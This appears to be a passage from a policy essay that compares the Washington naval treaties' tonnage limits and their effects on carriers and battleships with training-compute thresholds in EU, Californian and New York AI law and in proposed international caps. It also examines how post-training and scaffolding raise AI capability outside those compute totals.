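- The American navy's General Board insisted on finishing the 1916 programme as part of any deal.
- Britain was preparing to build at least eight new capital ships, and perhaps twelve.
- Most of the governments involved expected a treaty that would manage a build-up, not one that would cancel it.

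The Admiralty had projected that without an agreement Britain would finish 13 new capital ships by 1928 and the United States would have 24 modern ones. President Harding also prepared for the conference to fail. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge dined with him a month before it began and recorded that Harding felt strongly about getting six battlecruisers built. Lodge did not expect Japan or Britain to accept the American offer. If they refused, Harding wanted to use the refusal to persuade Congress to pay for the fleet.

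Maurer shows that the agreement could easily have failed, but not that the ships would then have been finished. He allows that the pace of American building depended on how much money Congress gave, and Hoffman's account of Congress makes the full programme look unlikely. But the treaty made no difference only if Congress would have refused to finish any of the ships without it. That is also hard to believe, because a half-built ship is much harder to cancel than a planned one. Maurer estimates that three American battleships were within eighteen months of completion, and that another year's work would have brought five more battleships and two battlecruisers past the halfway point.

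Berkowitz's argument has another problem. As Maurer points out in a note, Berkowitz also argues that the treaty spurred the development of new weapons, and compares it to price controls, which hold down some prices without removing the causes of inflation. But a treaty that only recorded what governments had already decided would not have pushed competition into other weapons. Costlow's argument has the same problem, since he concludes that treaties usually ratify earlier decisions but also that this treaty moved competition into cruisers and submarines.

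Budgets probably determined how much each navy could spend, and the treaty then affected what it bought. Without a treaty, a government that wanted to save money would still have built few battleships in the 1920s, but it would have had no particular reason to build cruisers of exactly 10,000 tons.

Maurer finds "considerable merit" in the argument that the naval competition moved into cruisers and submarines, but he judges that the cruiser race cost far less than the battleship race it followed. On this view, much less effort moved into other ships than navies gave up. Much of the money saved on battleships left naval budgets.

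### Five navies under one treaty

The same treaty applied to five navies in very different positions, so comparing them provides a rough natural experiment. If a limit on battleships is enough to make a navy build carriers, the navies with the lowest limits should have shifted furthest towards carriers. The table lists each navy's carriers, its carrier allowance and the large hulls it converted. It excludes carriers already built or under construction in 1922.

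| Navy | Carrier limit, tons | Unused in 1922, tons | Large hulls converted | New carriers in service by the end of 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 135,000 | 135,000, leaving out *Langley* | 2 cancelled battlecruisers | 3 |
| Britain | 135,000 | About 55,000 | 2 wartime ships | 2 |
| Japan | 81,000 | 81,000, as *Hōshō* was exempt | 1 cancelled battlecruiser and 1 cancelled battleship | 3 |
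| France | 60,000 | 60,000 | 1 unfinished battleship | 1 |
| Italy | 60,000 | 60,000 | None | None |

The British figure comes from the historian Joseph Moretz, who writes that the first American proposal, 80,000 tons, was roughly what the Royal Navy already had. He gives the final limit as 125,000 tons, but the treaty set it at 135,000. His account is further evidence against Tangredi's view that Britain was almost at its limit in 1922. Britain had used most of its remaining tonnage by 1930, when it finished converting *Courageous* and *Glorious*.

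France and Italy had the lowest battleship limits and built the fewest carriers. Italy used none of its 60,000-ton carrier allowance. Neither a low battleship limit nor a large unused carrier allowance was therefore enough to make a navy build carriers.

The United States and Japan differed from the others in several ways. Both had cancelled large, fast ships that were at the right stage of construction to be converted into carriers. Both expected to fight across the Pacific, where land-based aircraft could not reach most of the places that mattered, while Italy expected to fight in the Mediterranean, within range of its own airfields. The American and Japanese navies also owned their aircraft and trained their own pilots. In Britain, the Royal Air Force controlled carrier aircraft until the late 1930s, and in Italy the air force opposed giving the navy any aircraft. Five navies are too few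 to separate the effects of at least four differences.

The treaty mattered for carriers because it cancelled a handful of unfinished American and Japanese ships, making their hulls available for conversion. According to StrategyPage, 28 old American battleships were also scrapped, along with 30 British and 13 Japanese. Scrapping these obsolete ships freed crews and money, but nothing that a navy could use to operate aircraft.

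The treaties could also slow the growth of carrier forces, because governments that expected to negotiate lower limits had less reason to use their full allowances. According to a study that Costlow quotes, the Washington Treaty raised hopes of further cuts, which made it "inexpedient" for the British Admiralty to ask for more carriers or aircraft while politicians were discussing major reductions. Costlow says Congress similarly hesitated to pay for new or modernised ships because the next conference might scrap them.

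### What navies built when the limits ended

If naval officers preferred carriers by 1936, navies should have laid down many carriers and few battleships once the limits on total tonnage ended. The next table shows how many ships the five navies laid down from 1937 to 1939, including some that were never finished.

| Navy | Battleships | Fleet carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 1 |
| Britain | 7 | 6 |
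| Japan | 2 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 1 |
| Italy | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 10 |

Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty limits expired. Japan began *Yamato* that November. It had started designing the ship in 1934, the year it gave notice that it would leave the Washington Treaty. In the U.S. Naval Institute's account, the Japanese navy wasted money on the *Yamato* class and neglected intelligence and the defence of its merchant ships against submarines.

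Hoffman takes choices like these as proof that the treaties had forced the navies to build fewer battleships than they wanted. His own example is the American shipbuilding act of 1934, which covered seven battleships and only one carrier. This is weak evidence, because the navy then had less than 15,000 tons of its carrier allowance left, enough for one ship. The American figures for 1937 to 1939 are better evidence, because no treaty then limited the total tonnage of either type.

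Part of the rush was to replace old ships. Most battleships in service were at least twenty years old, and navies that wanted to keep battleships had to make up fifteen years of delayed building at some point. But they would not have replaced them if they had thought battleships were obsolete. The treaties had kept navies from building battleships but had persuaded few admirals that they could do without them.

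Britain is the partial exception. It began building six fleet carriers in these three years, two more than the other four navies combined. Its old carriers no longer counted toward a treaty limit.

Carrier supporters were still arguing for a change in priorities in December 1941, when the U.S. Naval Institute published an article urging the navy to build more carriers instead of a planned class of very large cruisers. Pearl Harbor and the loss of *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* settled the argument within days. The United States finished only two of the six large cruisers it had ordered.

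### Effects that the treaties can explain

The treaties had a clear effect on timing. Hoffman says that *Lexington* and *Saratoga* existed as carriers only because of the treaty, and Maurer's figures support him. Maurer expects that two battlecruisers would have passed the halfway point within a year, and these were almost certainly *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which were further along than their sisters. Congress had authorised the conversion of a coal ship into *Langley*, but it had refused every purpose-built carrier the navy had requested since 1918. Without the treaty, the navy would probably have got two battlecruisers in the mid-1920s and no large carrier for some years after. Its first purpose-built carrier, *Ranger*, did not enter service until 1934. By that measure, the treaty gave American officers as much as seven extra years to practise with large carriers. Without those years,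 the mock attacks on Panama and Pearl Harbor could not have taken place as they did.

Japan gained time in a similar way. Maurer notes that *Kaga* was due to be finished as a battleship in 1922 and that *Akagi* was being built as a battlecruiser. Both became carriers instead and later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The treaties' effect on ship size is even more certain, because designers worked directly to the treaty tonnage figures, as they did with *Wasp*, *Ryūjō* and the treaty cruisers. Tangredi's main claim, that a treaty set the American navy on the course of building large, fast carriers, is likewise about the type of carrier. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were large because they were built on battlecruiser hulls, and officers who had used them did not want to go back to smaller ships.

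The treaties also affected which countries gained. Hoffman estimates that Japan would have had about 55 percent of American capital-ship strength without the treaty, against 60 percent with it. That gain is small, and it depends on the assumption that, without the treaty, the United States would have finished ships that Congress might not have paid for. The freeze on bases probably helped Japan more. Maurer concludes that it gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific, at least at the start of a war. Samuel Eliot Morison, an admiral who wrote the best-known history of the American navy in the Second World War, blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines without defences. But Congress spent almost nothing on fortifying Hawaii, where the treaty allowed it, so it might not have fortified Guam even without the treaty.

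Japan gained most in the types of ship whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit. By 1927 it had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States. It had also built 72 destroyers since the war, while the United States had built 12. Hoffman argues that the lack of a limit caused this gap and that the London Treaty of 1930 stopped it from widening. The first treaty left Japan free to concentrate on these ships, but the United States was equally free to do so and chose to spend less.

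The treaties explain much less about the number of carriers and submarines that fought the war. The United States built nearly all of its 146 wartime carriers after the limits on total carrier tonnage ended, because it was at war and had the shipyards. The submarines that nearly cut off Britain's supplies belonged to Germany, which the Washington Treaty did not bind. The treaties also do not explain why aircraft became able to sink battleships. A torpedo bomber of 1941 could carry a heavier weapon much further than one of 1922 could, and it would have been as dangerous to a fleet of 24 modern American battleships as it was to the 15 that the treaty allowed.

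## What limits on AI training compute count

Most rules for the largest AI models measure them in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a computer, much as the naval treaties measured ships in tons. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. The totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times higher.

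As with standard displacement, the effect of a compute limit depends on what goes into the figure. A developer can make an AI system more capable in several ways:

- **Pre-training** is the first and general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data.
- **Post-training** is later training of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.
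- **Scaffolding** is software around the model, such as tools, memory, search or several agents working together. It leaves the model's weights, the internal values that training adjusts, unchanged.
- **Inference compute** is the compute a company spends running a trained model, including long reasoning and repeated attempts at a problem.

Training compute covers only pre-training and post-training. A developer can add scaffolding and inference compute without training anything.

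### Why rule-makers use training compute

Developers can work out training compute before they start, because they have already chosen the number of parameters (also called weights) and the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model will learn. Training a common type of language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers can also estimate the total from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve.

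Large training runs are also expensive and hard to hide, as battleships were. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At the same rate, 10^26 operations would take 200 years on 16 chips, or three months on about 13,000. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 of these chips.

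Training compute predicts capability fairly well among models built around the same time. As developers add parameters and data, a model's prediction errors fall smoothly, by a roughly similar proportion for each tenfold increase in compute. Models that predict better usually do better on other tasks too.

As methods improve, less compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 FLOP in two years. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but considers it the most suitable measure at present.

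### Compute triggers in European and American law

A rule can use a compute threshold as a ceiling, which forbids larger training runs, or as a trigger, which allows them but imposes duties on the developer. The 1922 limit of 35,000 tons on a new battleship was a ceiling. The thresholds in European, Californian and New York law are all triggers, so a company that meets the duties may train as large a model as it can afford.

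The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, which can mean before training begins. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and under the guidelines the Commission would enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

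California's threshold is ten times higher. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that Senate Bill 53 covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish safety information and report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who report dangers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter one, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

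New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The December version covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered some much cheaper models made by distillation, which means using a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

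The amendments dropped the cost test. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's law. California's definition does not mention distillation, so New York seems to have also dropped its clause on distilled models.

### Two proposed ceilings

The proposed ceilings are much lower than these triggers. Miotti (2023) published a draft treaty, written with Akash Wasil, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. The ban would cover possession and use as well as development, so it would apply to models companies had already trained.

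Under this draft, governments would review the limit at least once a year. The drafters expected dangerous systems to need less compute over time because of better algorithms and other improvements, including new ways of prompting a model. Better prompting does not add to the compute used to train a model, so the drafters planned to lower the limit partly to make up for gains that it did not count.

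Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the race to build it as a coordination problem that an international agreement could solve. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted has four main rules on training:

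- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who can see the code and the data.
- A run below 10^22 needs no approval.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP in a post-training run.

Companies had already trained models above the main limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and they count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They cite the Washington Treaty, which made navies scrap ships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have.

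But the agreement lets people keep older models and restricts changes to them, by counting any further training as post-training. Governments could not recall every copy of these models, because developers have released the weights of many of them publicly. The 1922 treaty similarly restricted changes to existing battleships, by letting modernisation add no more than 3,000 tons to each ship.

### Controls on chips and research

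The MIRI proposal covers far more than training runs, because Scher and colleagues do not think a compute limit would work on its own. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, the smallest group of chips that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough to reach that capability. The proposal would therefore also restrict research that reduces the compute needed.

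The restrictions would cover research into better ways of training general models, training methods designed to work outside monitored sites, and faster AI chips. An international body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. The ban would also cover teaching and publishing the prohibited research. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so a developer could not use a new method to get more out of the permitted compute. Applied research in fields such as medicine and climate modelling would remain free if it did not advance general capabilities.

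The agreement would also control the hardware. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Smaller groups could stay outside, since they would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations. Inspectors would check what the declared chips were doing, for example by measuring their power use or rerunning a declared task. If they could not tell whether chips were training a forbidden model, the owner would have to turn them off. The same international body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and the United States and China could jointly cap how many the world produced.

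These provisions would close several gaps left by a limit on training alone, while still allowing companies to run existing models. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can check whether someone is training a new model much more easily than whether an existing model is doing dangerous work. With 2025 methods, for instance, a company whose chips were connected by slow cables could run a model but not train one.

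The exemption for running models depends on how capable those models are. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They say that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well, with more intrusive inspections. The case for leaving inference out therefore gets weaker each time companies release a more capable model before an agreement. In a talk the same month, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it was already hard to tell benign AI activity from dangerous activity.

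The text doesn't make clear whether the research rules cover scaffolding. It restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, which could include better scaffolding, but its examples concern training methods and chips. Its definition of the methods used to create advanced models excludes anything that leaves the parameters unchanged.

### What goes into the total

All these rules count pre-training and none counts the use of a finished model, but they differ on the activities in between. The European column below follows the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts. "Not mentioned" means the law's counting rule does not address the activity.

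| Activity | EU AI Act | California and New York | MIRI's proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts, with a limit of 10^24 per run |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the original developer | Counts | Counts | Counts, with a limit of 10^23 per run |
| Later training by another company | Makes that company responsible for the new version if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Counts | Counts, with a limit of 10^23 per run |
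| Generating synthetic training data | Counts, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Does not count as training |
| Training a larger model for use in distillation | Does not count toward the smaller model | Not mentioned | Counts as the larger model's own run |
| Training helper models that score answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned | Counts as a separate run |
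| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Does not count if only people learn from it | Not mentioned | Each training run counts separately |
| Testing a model for capabilities and risks | Does not count | Not mentioned | Does not count as training |
| Running the model for users, including long reasoning | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count, but inspectors monitor the chips |
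| Scaffolding | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

The European rules are the most detailed. Under them, a developer should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but the exceptions can determine which side of the threshold the model falls on. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. It spends another 0.8 × 10^24 generating private training data and 0.4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is 10.2 × 10^24, just above the European threshold of 10^25. If the company published the generated data, it could leave out the compute used to generate it, and the total for the same model would fall to 9.4 × 10^24.

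The guidelines exempt public data because a developer often can't tell generated text from other text on the internet. The exemption for distillation could matter more. A small model can learn a great deal from a large one, and its official total need not include the compute that trained the large one. The large model has its own total, which can trigger duties for its developer, but a rule applied to each model separately will understate the compute that went into the small one.

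Under the European Commission's test, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties for the new version only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers will meet this test only in exceptional circumstances.

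The test is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. But a company could then use nearly 10^25 FLOP to improve a model that took 3 × 10^25 to train, without taking on those duties. The Commission assumes that changes below the one-third threshold will rarely alter a model's capabilities or risks enough to matter. That assumption is doubtful if a small amount of post-training can add a lot of capability.

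The MIRI proposal has a different weakness. It limits each training run, but neither its definitions nor its article on training contains a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could propose several post-training runs of just under 10^23 FLOP each. Those runs would need approval from inspectors, who could refuse, but runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. Miotti's draft is even less specific, since it bases its limits on the "compute required to develop" a system without defining which activities that includes.

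The drafters also define the unit of compute differently. Computers can store numbers with more or fewer digits, and they calculate faster with fewer. The European Commission counts every operation equally, while Miotti's draft defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. The MIRI agreement has developers calculate the total in two ways and use the higher result, so they can't reduce it by switching to numbers with fewer digits. The negotiators of 1921 had a similar problem when they limited ships by tonnage.

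Estimates can also be wrong. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 for a run that used 10.4 × 10^24. By comparison, the American navy left out 3,000 tons for each of its first two large carriers, about 9 percent of the declared figure.

### Capability tests and company size as alternatives

Compute works better as a first filter than as a measure of danger. Regulators can't study every model in depth, so a threshold lets them set aside most models using one number that developers can calculate themselves. Under the AI Act, the Commission can still place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact justify it. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, using test results and details such as the tools it is expected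 to use. Scaffolding can therefore affect how the Commission classifies a model, although it adds nothing to the compute total.

Testing capabilities from the start would avoid the need for a proxy. A test can detect an ability whether it came from pre-training, post-training or better tools. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

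This problem is much more serious for a ceiling than for a trigger. If a law attaches duties to releasing a model, the developer can test the finished model first. A ceiling is supposed to prevent anyone from creating the model, so a test on the finished model comes too late. Test results also depend on how much inference compute and which tools the testers use, and a low score may only mean that the test did not show everything the model can do.

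Regulators also have to decide what score is high enough. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model could drop out of the top group without becoming any safer, because its competitors had improved.

Another option is to regulate large developers instead of individual models. New York moved partly in this direction in 2026 when it replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with a revenue-based one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California also reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company's size is easy to check and does not depend on how it divides its compute between training and use. Duties on the whole company could also cover post-training, scaffolding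 and inference without a separate counting rule for each.

Revenue is a poor guide to capability, however, because a new company with rich investors can rent thousands of chips before it sells anything. In both states, revenue matters only if a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a large company that got similar capability from less training compute would fall outside both laws. California's legislature recognised part of this problem in the findings printed in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). It wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the most advanced ones, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

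## Capability gained through post-training and scaffolding

A developer that can't pre-train a larger model can still improve the one it has. It can train the model further on problems with checkable answers, train it to imitate a stronger model, or build better software around it without changing its weights. A limit on total training compute would apply directly to the first two methods, which add to that total, but not to the third. It would still restrain all three indirectly if they work well only on a model that has already had extensive pre-training.

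### How the methods work

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that has to pass tests. The model makes several attempts, the program marks each one, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing useful from that problem. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers therefore start from a pre-trained model, since a language model with random weights would almost never earn a reward. The compute used for reinforcement learning counts toward the model's training total.

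In distillation, the weaker model usually learns to imitate the stronger one's worked answers, which give it much more to learn from than being told only whether its own answers are right or wrong. Generally, only the weaker model's own training counts toward its total training compute.

Scaffolding changes the information a model has and what it can do while it works, for example by saving its notes from earlier steps or having several copies check each other's work. It adds to training compute only if the developer also fine-tunes the model to use these tools.

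### Early estimates in equivalent training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains in a common unit. They asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the new method. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given a search tool scores as well as a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and no tool, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of five.

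Most of the methods studied had gains above five, and some had gains above twenty. The table lists a selection of the methods. Training cost is a share of the original training compute, and running cost is a multiple of the model's previous running cost.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
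| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Running a model as an agent that learns from its mistakes (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

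Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters and access to tools, did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had used about twenty times as much training compute, so on those tests the tools helped Toolformer at least as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and don't have much confidence in any single figure. A gain on one task is also worth less than the same gain from pre-training, because pre-training usually improves a model at nearly everything. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests.

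For a training limit, how little compute these methods use matters more than exactly how much capability they add. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute. MIRI's proposed agreement would cap training at 10^24 FLOP. One percent of that is 10^22 FLOP, and anyone could carry out a smaller run without approval.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

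By 2025 developers were relying much more heavily on post-training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had used about 100 times more training compute for each new numbered generation of its GPT models. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had to estimate both totals.

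Epoch AI attributes the drop in training compute to new methods of reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. They then found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods give the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the new methods matches a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the older ones. The factor of ten is rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the test.

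OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough good training material, while its rival Anthropic was ahead at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

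If these estimates are right, a limit on training compute set between the two models' totals would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks. But no law capped OpenAI's training compute, so the case is not evidence that a limit pushes developers into post-training. OpenAI shifted to post-training because it was a better use of its money. Some navies similarly began work on carriers before any treaty limited battleships.

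The reduction in compute also applied only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. It puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A ceiling on individual training runs would not restrict most of that spending.

### How far reinforcement learning can grow

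Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Such increases added little to total training compute while post-training was about 1 percent of it, but a company that continues them soon has to increase its whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model, released a year later, as the result of large efforts in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. That description fits the prediction but doesn't establish how much compute the model needed.

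The philosopher Toby Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition:

1. With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent.
2. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33 to 66 percent.
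3. The second line is about half as steep for each tenfold increase, so the full rise from 20 to 80 percent would take 100 × 100, or 10,000 times, more reinforcement learning.

Ord found a similar slope in the training results for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model. He estimates that by October 2025 developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. In July 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

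Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's data are limited. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites experiments in which one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as fast as another, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

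Another objection, from a reader in the forum discussion of Ord's essay *How well does RL scale*, was that more training raises the level at which extra inference compute stops helping, so a developer can't replace that training by running an older model for longer. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning lets models make good use of longer reasoning, but replied that most of its benefit comes this way, and that users then pay for the longer reasoning every time they use the model.

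The figure of 10,000 is a weak basis for a forecast, since it depends mainly on one company's results in one mathematics competition. Ord's argument about the low starting point is stronger because it is arithmetic. Once reinforcement learning uses most of a model's training compute, its share of compute can't grow much faster than the total, and a ceiling on the total would stop that growth.

A separate cap on post-training might constrain developers less than it appears to. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as three times more inference compute. A developer held to a tenth of the post-training it wanted could therefore make up the difference by using three times as much compute to run the model, which would not fall under any limit on training.

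### What scaffolding adds to a finished model

The clearest measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. A model must work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

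The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes down. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even when set to use no extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that this is 34 points higher than its score with the standard harness at maximum reasoning.

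Extra inference compute doesn't explain the gain. The best run with OpenAI's features cost $18,817, while the best standard run cost $26,098. On games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with OpenAI's.

OpenAI would say that the standard harness handicaps the model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff members, explains that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI trains its models to keep that reasoning, so the better harness may mostly restore an ability the model already had from training. Even so, anyone who tested Astra only with the standard harness would have underestimated it by 37 points.

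Other systems add capability by doing more work on each problem. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a program that an independent researcher wrote for an earlier visual-puzzle test in the same series. For each puzzle, the program collects up to 29 attempts from three companies' models. Some attempts work from text, some from a picture of the puzzle, and some by writing code. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts and choose two answers to submit.

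The system scored 72.9 percent. Land compares this with 54.2 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro and 54.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, which he calls the best standalone models, but his results table shows that the Gemini score came from another company's scaffolding. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 52.9 percent, is a better baseline. It produced 21 of the system's 29 attempts and did all the judging.

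Most of Land's gain seems to come from making many varied attempts. On the public version of the test, his system solved 128 of 167 items, and submitting its two most common answers would have solved all but eight of those. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, about twenty times as much as GPT-5.2 alone, although failed requests to OpenAI's servers added to the cost.

Google's AI co-mathematician divides a research problem among agents that search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review each other's work. It uses standard Gemini models without special training. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 percent, on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, its main model, scored 19 percent alone.

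Some of the 29 points probably came from extra inference compute and a better model. Epoch AI ran both tests, but it normally limits how many tokens a model may generate, while the co-mathematician had no such limit and up to 48 hours per problem. Its agents could also call on Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system. But the scaffolding did contribute. In a separate test on Google's own problems, Zheng and colleagues describe reviewing agents that found logical errors in a draft solution and got them corrected. The models had made similar errors when working alone.

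| System | Test | Without it | With it | Change in compute or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's context features, GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | 62.7% | 99.9% | About 28% cheaper |
| The same kind of features, GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | One-sixth of the output tokens |
| Land's system, mainly GPT-5.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9% | 72.9% | About 20 times the cost |
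| AI co-mathematician, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro | FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 19% | 48% | Higher, with no token limit |

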